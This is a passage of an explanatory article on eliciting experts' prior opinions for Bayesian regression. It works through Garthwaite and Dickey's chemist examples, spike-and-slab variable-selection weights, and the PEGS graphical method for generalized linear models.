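- At point 1: β₁ + 400β₂ + 7β₃ + β₄ + β₅ = 24, so β₁ = −60.05.

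The best guesses are therefore b = (−60.05, 0.155, 1.09, 8.70, 5.60) for the constant, temperature, time, first gas and second gas. If T is the matrix of multipliers on the left-hand sides, with the equation for point 1 in the top row and the changes below it in order, then

b = T⁻¹(24, 16, 3, 23, −7)′

Each zero below the diagonal of T stands for a factor that was no longer being varied. The program must never fix a factor at the value the expert has just chosen, because one of the diagonal entries would then be zero and the equations would have no unique solution.

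The same matrix gives U. The program divides each range by 2 × 0.727 and squares the result, which gives spreads of 7.57 for the yield at point 1 and 15.61, 1.89, 47.30 and 7.57 for the four changes. These five quantities are uncorrelated, so their joint spread matrix D has these numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Since D = TUT′,

U = T⁻¹D(T′)⁻¹

For the second gas, the spread of the coefficient is 7.57 ÷ 1.25² = 4.84. The coefficient of the first gas is half the amount left after subtracting β₅ from the change between points 3 and 4. Its spread is therefore (47.30 + 4.84) ÷ 4 = 13.04, which gives a 50% credible interval of 8.70 ± 2.63. The corresponding intervals are 5.60 ± 1.60 for the second gas and 1.09 ± 0.36 for contact time.

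As long as every range in D is greater than zero, U is positive-definite, which the 1980 method cannot guarantee.

The temperature coefficient shows how much the result depends on the expert's choice of points. When the program raised the temperature to 425 °C, the chemist also shortened the contact time and doubled both gases, so none of his answers is about temperature alone. The spread of the coefficient is (15.61 + 1.00 + 13.04) ÷ 25², or 0.0474, where 15.61 comes from his range for the combined change, 1.00 from uncertainty about time and 13.04 from uncertainty about the two gases. The prior's one-in-four probability that heating lowers the yield comes from this sum, and the chemist never stated an opinion on it.

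The design points also determine the correlations. At point 4, the program raised the first gas from 2% to 4%, and the chemist responded by raising the second from 2% to 3%. His response implies that he expected errors about the two effects to partly offset each other, and it gives a correlation of −0.30 between the two effects. The correlation would have been zero if he had left the second gas at 2%, and −0.54 if he had raised it to 4% with the spread of its coefficient unchanged. Every value he chose was a whole number. A difference of one percentage point may not have meant much to him, but it changes the prior considerably.

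### If the coefficients were independent

A statistician might be tempted to skip the correlations and treat the five coefficients as independent. The chemist's own prior shows what this would do. The strong correlation between his constant and his temperature coefficient comes straight from the entries of U:

−18.59 ÷ √(7317 × 0.0474) = −0.998

At point 1, the full matrix U gives his average yield a spread of 7.57, so the scale of his uncertainty is 2.75 points. With only the diagonal of U, the spread would be

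7317 + 400² × 0.0474 + 7² × 0.250 + 13.04 + 4.84 ≈ 14,930

and the scale would be about 122 points. A chemist who had given even odds that the yield was between 22% and 26% would get a 50% interval from −65% to 113%, although the interval for each separate coefficient would be exactly as before.

Much of this damage is avoidable, because it comes from a constant that refers to 0 °C. If the statistician measures every factor from its value at point 1, the constant becomes the average yield there. That average is uncorrelated with all four slopes, by the property of CMV points, so assuming independence would do no harm at point 1.

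The slopes for temperature and the first gas have a correlation of −0.54, which does not depend on where zero is. Treating the slopes as independent would therefore still widen the 50% interval at point 2 from 7 points to 10.9. Choosing a sensible zero removes the most absurd results, but we still need to find out how the expert's opinions are connected.

### Predictions at the corners

The prior predicts the highest average yield, 87%, at 450 °C with 10 seconds of contact and the largest quantities of both gases. It predicts the lowest, 10%, with every factor at its minimum. Garthwaite and Dickey consider this range reasonable because the chemist had thought that some conditions should give more than 75% and others very little.

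The uncertainty around the predictions is harder to believe. The standard errors are 14.7 points at the highest yield and 15.7 at the lowest. The fitted t-distributions give a probability of about 15% that the average yield at the top corner exceeds 100%, and about 23% that the average at the bottom corner is negative.

Garthwaite and Dickey call these errors implausibly large and offer several explanations. An unbounded distribution cannot be exactly right for a percentage. The relationship may not be linear all the way to the corners. The prior may also overstate the chemist's uncertainty about the coefficients, though they say a cautious person would rather overstate uncertainty than understate it.

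Temperature accounts for most of the interval's width at the bottom corner, which is 50 °C below point 1. It contributes 50² × 0.0474 = 119 to a total spread of 147. Asking the chemist about a change in temperature alone might have narrowed the interval, or it might have shown that the chemist was that unsure.

Whether a prior that is too wide is safer than one that is too narrow depends on how it will be used. A wide prior gives more weight to real data once they are collected. But the chemist also wanted to use his opinion to design experiments, and a prior that overstates his uncertainty could lead him to spend expensive runs on conditions he already understands.

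The expert was pleased with the interview, felt that he had given meaningful answers and found it stimulating to work them out. The example shows that an expert can complete the interview and recognize the resulting coefficients as his own, but not that the prior was accurate, because Garthwaite and Dickey do not compare his predictions with actual yields.

### What the method leaves out

The expert must be able to set every factor to any value in its range, independently of the others. This rules out categorical factors, such as a choice between two catalysts, because no setting lies between them. It also rules out squared terms and interactions. If the model included squared temperature as a separate factor, the program could not fix the temperature and leave its square free.

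Garthwaite and Dickey expect this to matter little, since linear models often describe people's opinions well when the outcome only rises or only falls with each factor. That condition may not hold in chemistry. If a yield rises to an optimum temperature and then falls, a straight line cannot represent the optimum, which is the most important thing the chemist knows.

The prior has 22 hyperparameters (5 in b, 15 in U, and w and ν), and the chemist's final answers contain 22 independent pieces of information: k₁, k₂, five medians, five ranges and the ten settings he chose at the CMV points. The interview is therefore much shorter than in the 1980 method, but there are no extra answers to average, so an error in any one answer directly affects the prior.

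Garthwaite and Dickey acknowledge this weakness and suggest repeating the interview with the factors in a different order or with different fixed values. If gas had come first and temperature last, for example, the chemist would have had to answer a question in which only the temperature changed. The statistician could then combine the priors from the interviews into one.

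## Opinion about variables that may have no effect

The fluoride chemist was sure that all four of his factors affected the yield. Another industrial chemist, who wanted to make a chloride compound by a similar process, had seven factors and was sure of only four: the temperature in the tube, the contact time and the quantities of the two gases. He thought the other three might or might not affect the percentage of waste. These were the temperature of the input gases, the pressure and the back-mix temperature (back-mixing is when gas that has already reacted mixes with gas that has not).

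People planning an experiment are often unsure whether a variable has any effect. Leaving out a factor that matters can be a serious mistake, so the plan has to include every factor with a reasonable chance of mattering. Garthwaite and Dickey published a method for such cases in the *Annals of Statistics* in 1992. Their 1988 method was a special case that came out of the same work. *Quantifying and using expert opinion for variable-selection problems in regression* (Garthwaite and Dickey, 1996) discusses how to design experiments using the resulting prior.

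The chloride chemist thought there was a 10% chance that pressure mattered. If the interviewer had asked for the median and quartiles of its coefficient, he should have answered zero for all three, because 90% of his probability was at zero. A t-distribution fitted to those answers would have zero spread, so it would rule out any effect of pressure, and no amount of data could change that. A wider t-distribution would allow for an effect but lose the spike at zero, so no single t-distribution can represent his opinion.

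### One prior for each set of factors

Garthwaite and Dickey use a mixture instead. Each set of factors that might be the ones that matter has its own conjugate prior, and its weight is the probability that this set is the right one. If H₀ is the hypothesis that every factor matters, and H₁ to Hₕ are the other possibilities, the prior is

f(β, σ) = P(H₀) f(β, σ | H₀) + P(H₁) f(β, σ | H₁) + … + P(Hₕ) f(β, σ | Hₕ)

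In each part, the coefficients of the omitted factors are exactly zero. This is an approximation, because the spike at zero also represents nonzero effects that are too small to matter.

Three doubtful factors give eight possible sets, and specifying the best guesses and uncertainty matrix separately for each would take 250 numbers. Garthwaite and Dickey reduce this to the 44 numbers in b and U for the full model by making two assumptions about how the parts are related.

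One assumption is that, given σ, the prior for a smaller set is the full model's prior conditional on the missing coefficients being zero:

f(β₍ᵢ₎ | Hᵢ, σ) = f(β₍ᵢ₎ | H₀, σ, missing coefficients = 0)

Here β₍ᵢ₎ contains the coefficients that are nonzero under Hᵢ. A perfectly coherent expert whose knowledge came only from past runs of the same process would satisfy this.

The other assumption is that opinion about σ is the same in every part. Conditioning the whole prior, including σ, on the missing coefficients being zero would have been simpler, but then the chemist's opinion about random error would depend on which factors mattered. His answers gave w = 63.3 and ν = 7, and a best guess of −5.9 for the pressure coefficient, with a scale of 4.3. Zero is therefore mildly surprising, and in the conjugate prior a surprising value is evidence of a larger error variance. Conditioning on a zero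 pressure coefficient would raise w to about 70 and ν to 8.

Garthwaite and Dickey consider this inappropriate because an expert's idea of the random error often comes from other problems, perhaps ones involving the same equipment or techniques. For example, how well a chemist can measure waste has little to do with whether pressure affects the amount of waste.

### Where the mixture becomes a single distribution

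A mixture of t-distributions is difficult to elicit, because its quartiles have no simple relationship to the hyperparameters of the parts. Garthwaite and Dickey's main theorem identifies design points where this problem disappears. Let x be a CMV point, where the expert can predict best given the values of the fixed factors, and let y be the average outcome there. If all the fixed factors are certain to matter, then

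f(y | x) = f(y | x, H₀) = f(y | x, Hᵢ) for every i

and this distribution is a single t-distribution. The ordinary questions about medians and quartiles therefore still work.

This is because uncertainty about the average outcome at a CMV point is uncorrelated with the coefficient of every free factor, a property the 1988 method relies on. Given σ, all these quantities are normal, so uncorrelated means independent. The doubtful factors are all free at such a point, so learning that one of their coefficients is zero would not change the expert's distribution for y. Given σ, y therefore has the same distribution in every part as in the full model. Since σ also has the same distribution in every part, this remains true after averaging over σ. Mixing the parts therefore leaves the distribution of y unchanged, whatever the weights.

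A second theorem shows that the expert chooses the same CMV point whether or not he supposes that every factor matters. The interviewer can therefore ask where he could predict best without asking him to suppose this, and treat the answer as if it referred to the full model. This avoids an awkward question, since the chloride chemist thought the probability that all seven factors mattered was 0.004.

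At other design points, the expert's variance has two components, the average variance within the parts and the variance between their means. At the CMV point, all the means are equal, so the second component is zero, and the first is at its minimum.

### Assuming that one factor matters

The program obtained five of the chemist's CMV points in this way, fixing only the certain factors. It then kept the four certain factors at their values from point 5 and asked him to assume that one doubtful factor definitely mattered. It fixed that factor at a new value and let him choose values for the other two doubtful factors. He gave the median and quartiles for the waste and for the change from point 5.

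| Point | Assumed to matter | Input temperature (°C) | Pressure (atm above normal) | Back-mix temperature (°C) | Median waste (%) | Change from point 5: lower quartile, median, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | | 330 | 0 | 280 | 27 | |
| 6 | Input temperature | 390 (fixed) | 0 | 300 | 25 | −4, −2, −1 |
| 7 | Pressure | 350 | 0.5 (fixed) | 320 | 23 | −5, −4, −2 |
| 8 | Back-mix temperature | 350 | 0 | 315 (fixed) | 26 | −1.5, −1, −0.5 |

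Once he assumes that a factor matters, it counts as certain, so the theorem applies and his answers also hold for the full model. The three median changes give three equations:

- 60β₆ + 20β₈ = −2
- 20β₆ + 0.5β₇ + 40β₈ = −4
- 20β₆ + 35β₈ = −1

The solution is −0.029 points of waste per degree of input temperature (β₆), −5.9 per atmosphere of pressure (β₇) and −0.012 per degree of back-mix temperature (β₈).

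He left pressure at its lowest value whenever he had a choice, as the fluoride chemist did with his gases, so the theorem may not hold exactly at these points.

The interview also has a consistency check that the 1988 method lacks. For each pair of doubtful factors, the program fixes each factor in turn while the chemist chooses the other, which gives two estimates of how his opinions about them are connected. The two estimates should agree, but for the two temperatures they did not. When the program raised the input temperature by 60 °C, he raised the back-mix temperature by 20 °C, which implies a correlation of −0.19 between the two coefficients if we ignore pressure. When the program raised the back-mix temperature by 35 °C, he raised the input temperature by 20 °C, which implies a correlation of −1 and would make the uncertainty matrix invalid.

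The program averages the two values for this matrix entry, and the correlation in the final prior is −0.58. Garthwaite and Dickey report that the matrix had always passed their test for positive-definiteness, but the program runs the test after averaging, so the test can miss a contradiction like this one.

The compromise changes the prior noticeably. The chemist expected waste to fall by 2 points between points 5 and 6, where the input temperature rose by 60 °C. If none of the other doubtful factors matters, that is a fall of 0.033 points per degree. The finished prior gives 0.050 in that case, which is 50% more.

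### The eight weights

Garthwaite and Dickey found the weights by asking the chemist how likely each factor was to matter. He said 0.2 for the input temperature and 0.1 each for pressure and the back-mix temperature. If the input temperature mattered, he would raise the probability for the back-mix temperature to 0.2. Knowing whether pressure mattered would not change his opinion of either temperature.

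The probability that both temperatures matter is therefore 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. That leaves 0.16 for the input temperature without the back-mix temperature, 0.06 for the reverse and 0.74 for neither. Whether pressure matters is independent of both temperatures, so each of these probabilities is multiplied by 0.1 if pressure matters and by 0.9 if it does not.

| Doubtful factors that matter | Calculation | Weight |
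|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.74 × 0.9 | 0.666 |
| Input temperature | 0.16 × 0.9 | 0.144 |
| Pressure | 0.74 × 0.1 | 0.074 |
| Back-mix temperature | 0.06 × 0.9 | 0.054 |
| Both temperatures | 0.04 × 0.9 | 0.036 |
| Input temperature and pressure | 0.16 × 0.1 | 0.016 |
| Pressure and back-mix temperature | 0.06 × 0.1 | 0.006 |
| All three | 0.04 × 0.1 | 0.004 |

The finished prior for the pressure coefficient has 90% of its probability at exactly zero, a little over 9% below zero and a little under 1% above zero.

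Garthwaite and Dickey say the example shows that assessing the weights can be straightforward. The assessment was quick, but the weights have the least support of any part of the prior. The rest of the interview is about average outcomes, which the chemist could estimate from repeated runs. But nobody can observe that a coefficient is exactly zero, so there is no way to score his weight of 0.1 or to find out whether such judgements are usually too high or too low.

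It is also unclear how large an effect has to be to "matter". The chemist's best guess is that moving the back-mix temperature across its whole range of 130 °C would change the waste by only 1.5 points, while runs under identical conditions vary by about 8. Another expert might regard an effect that small as no effect and include it in the spike.

The number of sets doubles with each doubtful factor, so ten factors give 1,024 sets and twenty give more than a million. An expert who treats all the factors as independent needs to give only one answer per factor. The chloride chemist considered only pressure independent of the rest, so he needed four answers for eight weights. If he had treated all the factors as independent, his weight for "all three" would have been 0.002 instead of 0.004.

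Laud and Ibrahim, in *Predictive Specification of Prior Model Probabilities in Variable Selection*, ask the expert to predict the outcome of every run in the planned experiment instead of asking for the weights. The statistician starts with equal weights for all the sets and updates them as if an earlier experiment had given results scattered around those predictions. Sets that can reproduce the predictions with few factors gain weight. In an example with four ingredients of cement, predictions that depended on only two of them gave that pair a prior probability of 0.25, compared with 0.0625 under equal weights. However, Laud and Ibrahim derived those predictions from the data, so the example does not test the method on an expert.

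Their method would also lose the chloride chemist's opinion that the input temperature was twice as likely to matter as pressure. His best prediction would ignore all three doubtful factors, because each probably has no effect. Under Laud and Ibrahim's recommended settings, sets of variables of the same size that reproduce the predictions equally well get equal weights, so the input temperature would be no more likely to matter than pressure.

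*Bayesian Stability Selection and Inference on Selection Probabilities* (2024) describes a method that asks the owners of the data two direct questions about each variable. One answer expresses how relevant they think the variable is, and the other determines how much weight this opinion gets relative to the data.

### Priors with a spike but no expert

Most statisticians who want a spike at zero don't consult an expert. They use a default "spike-and-slab" prior, which Skinner, Guo and Li (2026), in *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, trace to work by Mitchell and Beauchamp in 1988. In its usual form:

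- βⱼ = 0 with probability 1 − θⱼ (the spike)
- βⱼ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τσ² with probability θⱼ (the slab)

In the default spike-and-slab prior, the inclusion probability θⱼ is usually the same for every factor, and the slab is centred on zero, so higher pressure is as likely to increase waste as to reduce it. The chemist's prior has the same kind of spike, but his inclusion probabilities differ between factors, and his slab for pressure is centred well below zero because he expected higher pressure to reduce waste.

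Chipman, George and McCulloch (2001), in *The Practical Implementation of Bayesian Model Selection*, defend default priors because they think it unrealistic to expect anyone to describe their uncertainty meaningfully when there are so many unknowns, as there are in most problems of this kind. They also warn that giving every set of variables equal weight is less neutral than it looks, because it favours medium-sized sets. Berger, García-Donato and Pericchi (2026), in *On Model Prior Probabilities in Variable Selection*, give the example of a million genes that might be related to a disease, where equal weights imply a probability of about 95% that between 499,000 and 501,000 of them are.

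Harold Jeffreys suggested giving each size of set the same total probability instead. For three doubtful factors, the three sets of weights compare as follows:

| Number of doubtful factors that matter | Chloride chemist | Equal weights | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.666 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.272 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.058 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

In a study of childhood obesity with 47 possible variables, Jeffreys' rule made the model with all 47 the most probable given the data, which Berger and colleagues consider incompatible with prior scientific beliefs. They compared eight default rules and could not choose one to recommend in general. With three doubtful factors, the rules give each factor a probability between 0.22 and 0.57 of having an effect. The chemist's probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1, so every default rule would have overstated his belief that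 these factors matter.

Defaults are hard to avoid with thousands of genes, since no expert could give an opinion on each one. The case for defaults is much weaker when a chemist has three doubtful factors, because the chemist can answer four questions in a few minutes and has reasons to think some factors more promising than others.

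## Drawing curves and bar charts: generalized linear models

An ecologist may know well where a rare animal lives, but the chemists' straight-line model cannot represent that knowledge. The outcome is whether the animal is present, so the model has to predict a probability, and a straight line eventually goes below zero or above one. The animal may also do best at intermediate altitudes or prefer one type of forest to another, and Garthwaite and Dickey's method allows neither an optimum nor a categorical factor.

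Paul Garthwaite and Shafeeqah Al-Awadhi developed a method for such cases and used it with ecologists in Queensland. The expert draws a curve or a bar chart for each factor, and a program converts the drawings into a prior. The version they published in 2006 was for logistic regression, the standard model for presence or absence. Garthwaite, Al-Awadhi and colleagues (2013), in *Prior distribution elicitation for generalized linear and piecewise-linear models*, extended it to other outcomes and found it practical for models with many coefficients. Doctors have also used the method, in a study of bowel cancer services in England that Garthwaite, Chilcott and colleagues (2008) describe in *Use of expert knowledge in evaluating costs and benefits of alternative service provisions*.

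A generalized linear model (GLM) is a regression in which a transformation of the average outcome is linear in the factors:

g(average outcome) = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βᵣXᵣ

The transformation g is the link function. In logistic regression it is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of presence. Log-odds can take any value, while p stays between zero and one. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and 0.9 has log-odds of 2.2. For counts, the usual link is the logarithm.

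The variability of a yes-or-no outcome follows from its probability, so logistic regression has no separate error variance, and the prior needs no w or ν. The prior is now a multivariate normal distribution for β with mean b and variance matrix U. Models with normal or gamma outcomes have an extra parameter, and Elfadaly and Garthwaite provide separate questions for it.

### Line segments and bars

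The method represents the effect of a continuous factor as straight lines joined at knots, on the scale of the link function. The slope of each line is a coefficient. If the animal does best at 600 metres, the lines can rise to a knot at 600 metres and then fall. For a categorical factor, each coefficient is the difference between one category and a reference category.

In the following invented example, an ecologist gives her opinion about a gliding marsupial and a single continuous factor, the distance from permanent water. The knots are at 0, 1 and 2 km.

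| Distance from water | Median probability of presence | Log-odds | Slope from the previous knot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km (reference) | 0.6 | 0.405 | |
| 1 km | 0.3 | −0.847 | −1.25 |
| 2 km | 0.2 | −1.386 | −0.54 |

The constant β₁ is the log-odds at the reference point, β₂ is the slope over the first kilometre and β₃ is the slope over the second. At a site 1.4 km from water, the log-odds are β₁ + β₂ + 0.4β₃ = 0.405 − 1.253 − 0.4 × 0.539 = −1.06, which is a probability of 0.26.

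### Setting up the model

The software is called PEGS (Prior Elicitation Graphical Software). According to the Open University's download page, *Prior distribution assessment for multivariate models*, the programs are free and their output is ready for R or for WinBUGS, a program for Bayesian analysis. PEGS-GLM keeps the interview simple by treating opinions about different factors as independent, while PEGS-GLM2 lets them be correlated.

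On the first screen, the expert chooses ordinary linear, logistic or Poisson regression (for counts), or combines one of nine distributions with a link function from a list. She can also type in her own link function and its inverse, and the program checks that each undoes the other. Most ecologists would presumably want a statistician's help at this stage.

She then enters the range of the outcome and describes the factors. For a continuous factor, she gives a minimum, a maximum and a reference value, and the program proposes the knots. For a categorical factor, she lists the categories and picks one as the reference. The model's origin is the setting at which every factor has its reference value.

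The expert gives a median and quartiles for the average outcome at the origin. If the outcome is presence or absence, this average is the proportion of such sites where the animal lives. Suppose she gives a median of 0.6 and quartiles of 0.5 and 0.7. On the log-odds scale the quartiles are 0 and 0.847, so the constant has a standard deviation of 0.847 ÷ 1.349 = 0.63.

### Drawing the medians

The expert now considers one factor at a time, assuming that all the others are at their reference values. The program marks her median of 0.6 on the graph, and she treats it as correct. She clicks on a vertical line at each of the other knots to show her median there, and the program joins the points. For a categorical factor, she sets bar heights in the same way. She can move any point until the picture looks right.

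Calculating b takes only subtraction. Her medians of 0.6 and 0.3 have log-odds of 0.405 and −0.847, and subtracting the first from the second gives −1.25 as the best guess of the first slope. If the knots were 2 km apart, the program would halve this to get the slope per kilometre. A median on the probability scale converts to the median on the log-odds scale because the link function is increasing. For a normal distribution, this median is also the mean.

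*Indirect prior elicitation for generalised linear models with R package indirect* places the method among the "conditional mean priors" that Bedrick, Christensen and Johnson introduced in 1996. For these priors, the expert describes the average outcome at chosen settings without having to think about β.

The log-odds scale magnifies small errors in low probabilities. An expert who clicks on 0.02 when she means 0.01 changes the log-odds by 0.70, more than half the size of the first slope in the example. Clicking on 0.51 instead of 0.50 changes them by only 0.04. For a rare animal, typing in the numbers is therefore safer than clicking on a graph that runs from zero to one.

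### Checking several factors at once

So far the expert has considered changes in only one factor at a time, with the others at their reference values. The model adds up the factors' effects on the log-odds scale, and the total can surprise her. Suppose three factors would each lower the probability from 0.6 to 0.3 on their own. Together they lower the log-odds by 3.76, which leaves a probability of 0.03.

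PEGS therefore shows its predictions for six combinations of the factors. Two give the lowest and highest predicted outcomes, two have every factor at its minimum or its maximum, and the other two have every factor a third or two thirds of the way along its range. The expert can replace any combination that would not occur. Predictions outside the range she gave at the start appear in red.

If the predictions look too extreme, she can shrink them with a scale factor that multiplies every coefficient except the constant. A factor of 0.67 would raise the 0.03 to 0.11. But it would also raise the probability for each factor on its own from 0.3 to 0.39, which contradicts what she drew. The program lets her revise the rescaled graphs, but the model can't fit both opinions because it has no interactions. An expert who thinks the second and third drawbacks of a site matter less than the first needs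 a different model.

### How the slopes depend on the constant

Next, the expert supposes that the true probability at the origin is her upper quartile, 0.7, and redraws the rest of the curve. The program first proposes the same shift in log-odds everywhere, which would raise 0.3 to 0.40 and 0.2 to 0.28. If she accepts, her slopes stay the same, and the program records them as independent of the constant.

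Suppose she thinks that the proposal goes too far and gives 0.35 and 0.24. The first slope then changes from −1.25 to −1.47, while the second barely moves. The covariance between the constant and a slope is

change in the slope × variance of the constant ÷ change in the constant

For the first slope this is −0.214 × 0.394 ÷ 0.442 = −0.19. This means she believes that if the animal is more common near water than she thought, its numbers probably fall off more steeply.

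An expert who accepts the default curve is stating a substantive opinion, that her slopes are independent of the constant. She will accept it if she is tired or doesn't see what the question is for. Elfadaly reports that experts commonly change the quartile values the program proposes, which is some reassurance.

### Quartiles in sequence

The final task for each factor is to give quartiles. The expert first gives them treating only the median at the reference point as correct. Then she treats the median at the next knot as correct too and gives new quartiles for the knots beyond it. She continues in this way until only the last knot remains.

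| Medians she treats as correct | Quartiles at 1 km | Quartiles at 2 km |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 at 0 km | 0.20 and 0.40 | 0.12 and 0.32 |
| 0.6 at 0 km and 0.3 at 1 km | | 0.15 and 0.26 |

At 1 km, the quartiles of 0.2 and 0.4 have log-odds of −1.386 and −0.405. Dividing their difference, 0.981, by 1.349 gives a standard deviation of 0.73. This is also the standard deviation of the first slope, since the constant is fixed for this question. The same calculation at 2 km gives a standard deviation of 0.92 at first, and 0.51 once she knows the value at 1 km.

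The drop from 0.92 to 0.51 shows how closely her opinions about the two points are connected. Let V₁ be the variance at 1 km, V₂ the variance at 2 km, and V₂.₁ the variance at 2 km when the value at 1 km is known. Then

covariance = √(V₁ × (V₂ − V₂.₁))

With V₁ = 0.529, V₂ = 0.843 and V₂.₁ = 0.261, the covariance is 0.555 and the correlation is 0.83. The second slope is the difference between the two log-odds, so its variance is 0.529 + 0.843 − 2 × 0.555 = 0.262, and its standard deviation is 0.51. The two slopes are almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. The points are strongly correlated mainly because the second kilometre starts where the first one ended.

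Unlike in the 1980 method, the imagined information never contradicts the expert. In a normal distribution with a known variance matrix, learning one value reduces the uncertainty about the others by an amount that doesn't depend on what the value is. The interviewer can therefore always suppose that the expert's median was right, so the expert has no medians to revise.

She still has to revise intervals, though, and she may revise them too little. If she narrowed her range at 2 km only half as far, to between 0.135 and 0.29, the correlation between the points would fall from 0.83 to 0.63, and the standard deviation of the second slope would rise from 0.51 to 0.73. An expert may also narrow her intervals too much. If she is told repeatedly that her medians were correct, she may become more confident in all of them, and the program would record this as a strong correlation.

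Another limitation is that the formula always takes the positive square root, although the narrowing of an interval shows only how strongly two points are connected, not in which direction. Taking the positive root means assuming that if the animal is more common than expected at 1 km, it is probably more common than expected at 2 km as well. This is reasonable for neighbouring points on a curve but less safe for categories, since an expert may believe that an animal rarer than expected in one type of forest must be more common in another.

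### Why the variance matrix is valid

The sequence of questions keeps the variance matrix positive-definite as long as learning more never makes the expert less certain. In the example, the determinant of the matrix for the two points is V₁ × V₂.₁, the product of the variances she gave at each step. Each further knot adds another factor. Every factor is positive because every interval has some width, so the determinant is positive. The same holds for the smaller matrix that remains when some of the points are already known. Elfadaly builds the full matrix backwards, starting from the last knot and adding the others one at a time.

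If the expert widened her interval at 2 km after learning the value at 1 km, V₂ − V₂.₁ would be negative and the covariance would not exist. The program prevents this by drawing her previous quartiles as red lines and rejecting new ones outside them. A range that lies inside another is narrower in both probability and log-odds. Requiring only a narrower range of probabilities would not be enough, because the range from 0.02 to 0.12 is half as wide as the range from 0.4 to 0.6 but more than twice as wide in log-odds.

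The last calculation allows for uncertainty about the constant. If A is the variance matrix of the slopes when the constant is known, c contains their covariances with the constant, and v is the variance of the constant, the full variance matrix of the slopes is

A + cc′/v

This raises the standard deviation of the first slope from 0.73 to 0.79. The finished prior for the example is as follows.

| Coefficient | Best guess | Standard deviation | Correlation with the constant |
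|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (β₁) | 0.41 | 0.63 | |
| Slope from 0 to 1 km (β₂) | −1.25 | 0.79 | −0.39 |
| Slope from 1 to 2 km (β₃) | −0.54 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

Under this prior, the probability of presence at 1 km has a 50% chance of being between 0.20 and 0.42. This is slightly wider than the range of 0.2 to 0.4 the expert gave when she could treat the value at 0 km as known.

### The number of answers

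The ecologist gave 13 answers about her single factor: three at the origin, two further medians, two revised medians and six quartiles. With five factors, each with three knots besides the reference, she would have to give 93 answers. Sixty of these would be quartiles, 12 for each factor. The number of quartiles grows fast as knots are added, and a single factor with nine knots besides the reference would need 90.

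PEGS shortens the work by extrapolating from the quartiles the expert gives at one knot of a continuous factor. It draws straight lines from the reference point through those quartiles, on the scale of the link function, and proposes quartiles at the other knots. In the example, the quartiles at 1 km were 0.2 and 0.4, so the program proposed 0.08 and 0.38 at 2 km, which the ecologist narrowed to 0.12 and 0.32. For categories, the program suggests keeping the quartiles the same as the expert learns about other categories, which amounts to assuming independence.

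The expert gives many answers, but they contain little redundancy. Each pair of quartiles determines a single entry of the variance matrix, so an error in one careless pair enters the prior uncorrected, as in Garthwaite and Dickey's method. Kadane and Wolfson advise asking more questions than necessary and reconciling the answers, but this would lengthen an already long interview.

### Correlations between factors

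Once the constant is known, the original method allows correlation between slopes for the same factor, such as two slopes for distance from water, but not between slopes for different factors, such as distance from water and tree cover. Garthwaite and Al-Awadhi adopted this as a simplification. The expert considers only one factor at a time, and the matrix A has a separate block for each factor and zeros elsewhere. A is valid whenever its blocks are. Slopes for different factors can still be correlated through the constant, but only weakly. For example, two slopes that each have a correlation of −0.39 with the constant have a correlation of 0.15 with each other.

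The method avoids the worst effect of assuming independence, because its constant refers to conditions the expert has thought about rather than an impossible point like 0 °C. But an expert can have good reasons to link her opinions about different slopes. If the ecologist is unsure how much the animal depends on cover from predators, her opinions about the effects of tree cover and shrub cover should rise or fall together. In the fluoride chemist's prior, the slopes for temperature and the first gas had a correlation of −0.54.

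Elfadaly offers three ways to put such correlations into the prior. The first extends the sequence of conditional quartiles from one curve to two. In his illustration, the screen shows a graph for height above a graph for weight. The expert treats more and more of the medians for height as correct, and each time gives new quartiles for weight. Then she also treats the medians for weight as correct, one by one. With three knots besides the reference on each curve, this requires 24 quartiles for one pair of factors, although the program again proposes many of them.

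These answers also imply a new variance matrix for weight, which may disagree with the one the expert gave when she considered weight alone. Elfadaly keeps the original matrix and rescales the covariances to fit it, and he proves that the matrix for the pair remains valid. But when several pairs overlap, as when height is correlated with weight and weight with age, the complete matrix may be invalid, and the expert then has to revise her answers.

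The second way needs only one answer per pair. The program shows the expert her curve for one factor and a higher curve, and asks her to suppose that the higher one is correct. She then moves a slider to shift her whole curve for the other factor up or down until it matches her new opinion.

To get a whole block of covariances from one number, Elfadaly first converts each factor's coefficients into uncorrelated quantities with a variance of 1. He then assumes that every quantity for one factor has the same correlation with every quantity for the other. If each factor has three coefficients, this correlation must be less than one third in size, because the correlation between the two factors' sums is three times as large and cannot exceed 1. The slider runs from −1 to 1 and in effect sets the correlation between the two sums. Red lines on the graph show how far the curve can move.

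An expert who thinks that only the first segments of two curves are connected cannot express this with one slider. Elfadaly acknowledges that the assumption will sometimes be inappropriate. He also extended the mathematics to any number of factors but left this out of the software, because the expert would have to imagine changes in several graphs at once and judge their combined effect on another graph.

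The third way treats all the factors alike. The expert fills in a table with numbers for the relative strengths of the correlations. Only their ratios matter, so 6, 3 and −3 mean the same as 2, 1 and −1. The program multiplies the numbers by a constant and works out how large the constant can be before the matrix becomes invalid. The expert then changes one curve's slopes by a fixed amount and moves a slider, which changes all the other curves, until the picture matches her opinion.

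How large the constant can be depends on whether her ratings are consistent with one another. Suppose there are three factors with one coefficient each. If she rates all three correlations as equal and positive, they can take any value up to 1. If she rates the first coefficient as positively correlated with the other two, but those two as negatively correlated with each other, all equally strongly, every correlation must be smaller than 0.5 in size. The slider may therefore stop well before the correlations are as strong as she believes, in which case she has to reconsider her ratings.

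| Method | What the expert gives | Extra answers for one pair of factors | Extra answers for five factors (ten pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional quartiles | Quartiles for one curve, given points on the other | 24 | 240, possibly with an invalid matrix |
| One slider per pair | The shift in one curve if another is higher | 1 | 10 (not in the software) |
| Relative strengths | A rating for each pair and one slider setting | 2 | 11 |

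The counts assume three knots besides the reference for each factor. Elfadaly considers the third method very promising, and it is the only practical one for more than two or three related factors. The first is the most flexible and suits a model in which one pair of factors is strongly connected and the rest hardly at all. The expert can also use the first method for the most strongly correlated pair and the ratings for the others. Elfadaly's case for all three methods is mathematical, since the experts in his thesis gave their opinions about a different kind of model, in which the outcome has several categories. It is not yet known whether people can judge how one curve would move if another were higher.

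### Outcomes with several categories

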